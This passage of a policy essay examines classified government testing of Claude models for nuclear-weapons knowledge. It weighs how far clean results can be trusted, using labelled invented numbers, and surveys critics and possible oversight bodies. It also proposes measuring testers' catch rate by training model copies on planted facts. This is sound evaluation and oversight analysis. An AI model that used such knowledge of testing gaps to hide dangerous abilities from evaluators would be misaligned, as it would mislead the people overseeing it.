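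Anthropic's voluntary reviews would not show classified findings to outsiders either. The company plans to give outside reviewers its Risk Reports with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it would have to redact classified findings. It also promises to share the full text with at least 200 employees. Most of them presumably lack clearances, so Anthropic could not lawfully include classified findings in the reports at all.

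## How far a secret test result can be trusted

When a developer releases a model after reporting that government experts tested it in secret, readers can reasonably assume the experts found nothing serious only if the test was likely to find a problem and the developer would have acted on one. NNSA and Anthropic have not published enough about the Claude tests to establish either condition.

The problem extends beyond nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Outsiders can repeat many unclassified AI tests, but nobody without a clearance can repeat NNSA's.

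### What the statement leaves out

The public does not know how hard the testers tried. The closest public figure is the 30 days that Biden's 2024 memorandum, now rescinded, gave DOE for initial evaluations. That could mean one specialist working part-time or a team of twenty working full-time. Effort matters because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, or from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and the testers have a one-in-ten chance of finding it each day. They would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it within five days and an 88 per cent chance within twenty. A state weapons programme could question the model for months, so it might find an ability that the testers missed.

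The meaning of a result also depends on whether the model's refusals and filters were on. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product a developer makes by adding an interface, data and safety filters to the model. One model can be used in several systems with different risks. A clean result from a version of Claude that rarely refuses would be much more reassuring than one from the commercial version, because a model that lacks the knowledge is safe with or without filters.

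The classified copy of Claude was probably also worse at finding information than the public version, which has been able to search the web since 2025. Top Secret networks have no connection to the internet, so the copy could not have done the same. Testers could have loaded a large collection of public documents to compensate, but no public account of the tests mentions one. Without it, they might have underestimated how well the model could gather and compare scattered facts.

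Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers compared the model's answers with what a user could have found elsewhere. Without that comparison, the testers might have flagged an answer that is in ordinary textbooks, or excused one because each fact in it was public.

Outsiders also don't know how much help from an AI model NNSA would consider too much, because it has not published a threshold in words or numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on whether it expresses its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer's critical threshold for CBRN weapons includes "a meaningful uplift to an expert's ability" to develop a new threat. Two competent testers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear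 engineering, where Cold War risk analyses established levels of risk that society accepted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has published a goal of no more than about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The released model may differ from the one the experts tested. Developers often continue training until shortly before release, and afterwards they change the filters and connect the model to new tools. These changes may well be harmless, or even make the model safer, but the earlier result would no longer cover the changed model.

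### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would give serious help to someone building a nuclear weapon. A classified test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models. The outsider does not know the test's catch rate, the share of dangerous models it flags.

If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous and the test flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, it clears the other 855. If it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models, it also clears the remaining 10, so 10 of the 865 cleared models, or about 1.2 per cent, are dangerous. If it catches only half, it clears 50 dangerous models, and about 5.5 per cent of the cleared models are dangerous.

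| Catch rate | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 855 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

In general, if p is the starting chance, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless models wrongly flagged, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is:

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

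The false-flag rate has little effect on how far a clean result can be trusted. If the test flagged 20 per cent of harmless models instead of 5, the chance that a cleared model is harmful would rise only from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent at the higher catch rate, and from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent at the lower one. The starting estimate matters much more. Someone who gives great weight to the physical barriers the Frontier Model Forum emphasises might start at 1 per cent, and end at about 0.5 per cent after a clean result from a test that catches half of harmful models. Someone who started at 30 per cent would end at about 18 per cent after the same result.

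Public evidence, such as a model's skill at ordinary physics, can help an outsider make a starting estimate of how likely the model is to have dangerous knowledge. How often the test catches such knowledge depends on the questions, the effort and the judges, all of which NNSA keeps secret. The 96 per cent accuracy that Axios reported is for Anthropic's classifier, not NNSA's test.

All these figures assume that the outsider knows the result was clean. Knowing only that a model was tested and released is weaker evidence, because NNSA cannot stop a release. A developer might decide that a worrying finding was tolerable, or might receive it after the launch. Suppose developers release every cleared model and also half of the flagged ones, unchanged. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, the released models would include 55 dangerous and about 878 harmless ones, so 5.9 per cent would be dangerous.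 A test that caught only half of the dangerous models would leave the outsider slightly better off, provided developers always acted on its results. If developers released every model unchanged, 10 per cent would be dangerous, however good the test was.

A long run of clean results would not show that the test was thorough. If the models were unrelated, a test with a 90 per cent catch rate would clear ten in a row about 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for a test with a 50 per cent catch rate. An unbroken record is therefore slightly more likely with the worse test.

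### The "security theatre" criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, one of several sceptics in WIRED's report on the classifier, called the effort "security theater". Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argued that a model never trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. If NNSA found none, that would show only that the model lacked the data, not that the questions were thorough. She has similarly complained that in military AI, "vague claims of capabilities" are displacing proven methods of evaluation.

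Her point about thoroughness is sound, and the run of ten clean results illustrates it. Her claim that the model has nothing to reveal is less secure, because a model that doesn't know a secret might still work it out. It is also hard to verify that the model doesn't know any secrets, because its training data may include leaked details and DOE won't say which web pages are accurate.

The Nth Country physicists worked out a bomb design from open sources, but whether a model could do the same is uncertain. The best evidence that models can discover things nobody has written down comes from software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model could surpass almost all humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability that nobody knew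 about cannot have been in the training data. But a model looking for one can test its guesses by running the program. A model reasoning about a warhead from public sources cannot test its guesses in a comparable way, because the experiments and the best simulation codes are secret. Models may therefore be able to derive weapons knowledge, but their success in software does not show that they have done so.

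Khlaaf's criticism is probably strongest for the first models that NNSA tested. Few people would have expected Claude 3 Sonnet to derive anything important about weapon design, so NNSA would have learned little from a clean result. The same reasoning is less reassuring for models that are much better at physics and mathematics.

She also has a point about how Anthropic presented the work. In nuclear policy, "safeguards" usually means the international measures that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* uses the word for a filter on chatbot conversations, which does not check for diversion. Announcing nuclear safeguards also advertises the company's product by implying that it is powerful enough to need them.

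Other critics in WIRED's report wanted Anthropic to state its threat model, meaning who might misuse Claude, what they already have, and which part of the work the model would help with. The request is reasonable because a clean result means something different for each kind of user. Anthropic referred only to "nuclear proliferation risks" in its announcement.

Secrecy does not justify NNSA's vagueness about which threat worries it most. The Frontier Model Forum openly says it fears that AI may help people acquire nuclear material from civilian sites or sabotage them. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which helped organise consultations on the subject, has published its conclusions and recommended permanent channels between nuclear security experts and AI developers. NNSA could presumably say, in similarly general terms, whether it worries most about a terrorist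 group with stolen material or a government trying to shorten its design work.

### Who could check the tests

A useful check on NNSA's tests would need people who have clearances, know enough to judge the questions, have little stake in the answer and can tell the public something about what they find. Several bodies meet some of these conditions, but as of November 2026 there is no public sign that any of them has examined the tests.

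Congressional committees that oversee NNSA can hear classified evidence and can cut the agency's budget if it refuses to answer. Members do not need security clearances, but their staff do. A committee could find out how many days the testers spent and whether the model's refusals were turned off, but its members would rarely know whether the questions were good. Congress was better equipped from 1946 to 1977, when it had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep fully informed. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some lawmakers attacked the administration's overall approach to AI as "ad-hoc" in August 2026.

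DOE's inspector general can examine NNSA's records without a request. Auditors could check whether the testers followed their own procedures, kept complete records and told the developer promptly about problems, and could publish an unclassified summary. They would be unlikely to overrule a weapon designer on physics. The office's independence is also limited, because a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

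The Government Accountability Office (GAO) answers to Congress, so the president has much less control over it. It has audited NNSA for decades and has staff with security clearances. Its covert tests of chatbots on conventional attacks show that it can question AI models itself and find experts to judge the replies. An audit of the nuclear tests would be a natural next step if a committee asked for one. Senator Hassan, who requested the chatbot tests, will soon chair a committee that could request this audit.

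A second weapons laboratory would bring the technical knowledge that auditors lack, but it would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. In the invented example, a model that passes one test with a 50 per cent catch rate still has a 5.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Passing a second test of the same quality, with unrelated errors, lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. If both laboratories use the same questions and judge the replies in the same way, it stays at 5.5 per cent. It would therefore be better for each laboratory to write its own questions and compare them afterwards.

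JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances who advise the US government, is further removed from the laboratories. In 2006 it reviewed their estimates of how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last, and the public received a short unclassified version of its findings. JASON could do the same for an AI test by reading the questions and transcripts in secret and publishing a few pages on whether the method was sound. A government agency would still have to commission the study.

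Specialists at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs British warheads, could test a model with their own questions, and they do not work for NNSA. A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States exchange classified information on nuclear weapons. But the two countries' weapons programmes have cooperated for so long that they may overlook the same things, and the British government would be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrassed its closest ally.

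### Lessons from the classified cyber tests

Order 14409, which created classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities in June 2026, has attracted more criticism than NNSA's programme, but much of that criticism applies to both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the GAO no role and offers no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and outsiders can eventually examine records. She also cites news that, within days of the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If CAISI did stop, outsiders lost one of the few official sources on what named models can do.

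Hickok may overstate how completely the order closes off these routes. The GAO's powers come from statute, so it can begin an audit without having a role in the order. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has also filed freedom of information requests, asking four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because new models are already passing through the review. A similar request to NNSA would not produce Restricted Data, but it might produce the agreement with Anthropic or a list of tested models, though nobody appears to have sued for those.

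In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches similar conclusions from a very different outlook. He accepts that the government should hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide definitions or the criteria for judging a model. If everything is secret, people can suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and political motives when they reject one. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm after the government approved its model. The same question arises if a developer relies on a summary from NNSA.

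*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, focuses more on who does the testing. The National Security Agency both helps write the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu adds that developers may decline to join a voluntary scheme if they cannot examine the tests or see whether officials apply them consistently.

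She proposes that the Pentagon assign the testing to federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government. A centre would test the model in an isolated environment, preserve full logs and write a classified report on its methods, results and limitations. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The last option is valuable because testers who run out of time could use it instead of clearing the model. The director of the National Security Agency would still make the final decision.

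Liu roughly estimates that the programme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, that is about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. She acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and that the GAO has criticised how the government manages such centres, but she thinks these problems do little to reduce the centres' technical ability. The centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government that pays them.

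The proposal would change less for nuclear tests than for cyber tests, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are already federally funded research and development centres. NNSA could still apply the principle by having one laboratory write the questions and set the standard while another questions the model and marks the replies. Each would have a record that the other could check. Because both report to NNSA, a body outside the agency would also have to see the records.

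### Measuring the catch rate

NNSA could use planted secrets to measure what share of dangerous models its testers would miss, which none of these bodies could learn from reading transcripts. A developer would train some copies of a model on an invented fact, such as the biscuit company's resting time for its dough, and mix them with unaltered copies. Testers who knew the fact would question all the copies without knowing which were which. The share of altered copies they identified would be an estimate of their catch rate. If they identified all 20 of 20 altered copies, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above about 86 per cent.

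Everything in such an exercise would be harmless, so NNSA could publish the result. The exercise would measure recall much better than derivation, because the developer would have put the answer into the model. A separate exercise could measure derivation by having testers try to get the model to work out an industrial process that its owner had never published. Testers might try harder than usual if they knew that somebody was measuring their performance, so the result would probably be an upper estimate of how well they usually do.

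NNSA could also publish basic facts about every real test: which version of the model it examined, how many days the specialists spent, whether the model's refusals were turned off, and whether the specialists compared its answers with other sources. None of this would reveal a design secret. NNSA should publish these facts whatever the result, because if it published them only after clean results, silence would suggest a failure. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor without a security clearance could use it to confirm that the developer had released the version that NNSA tested.

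The verdicts could go to a cleared congressional committee. Its members could then say publicly whether developers had acted on NNSA's findings, without revealing them.
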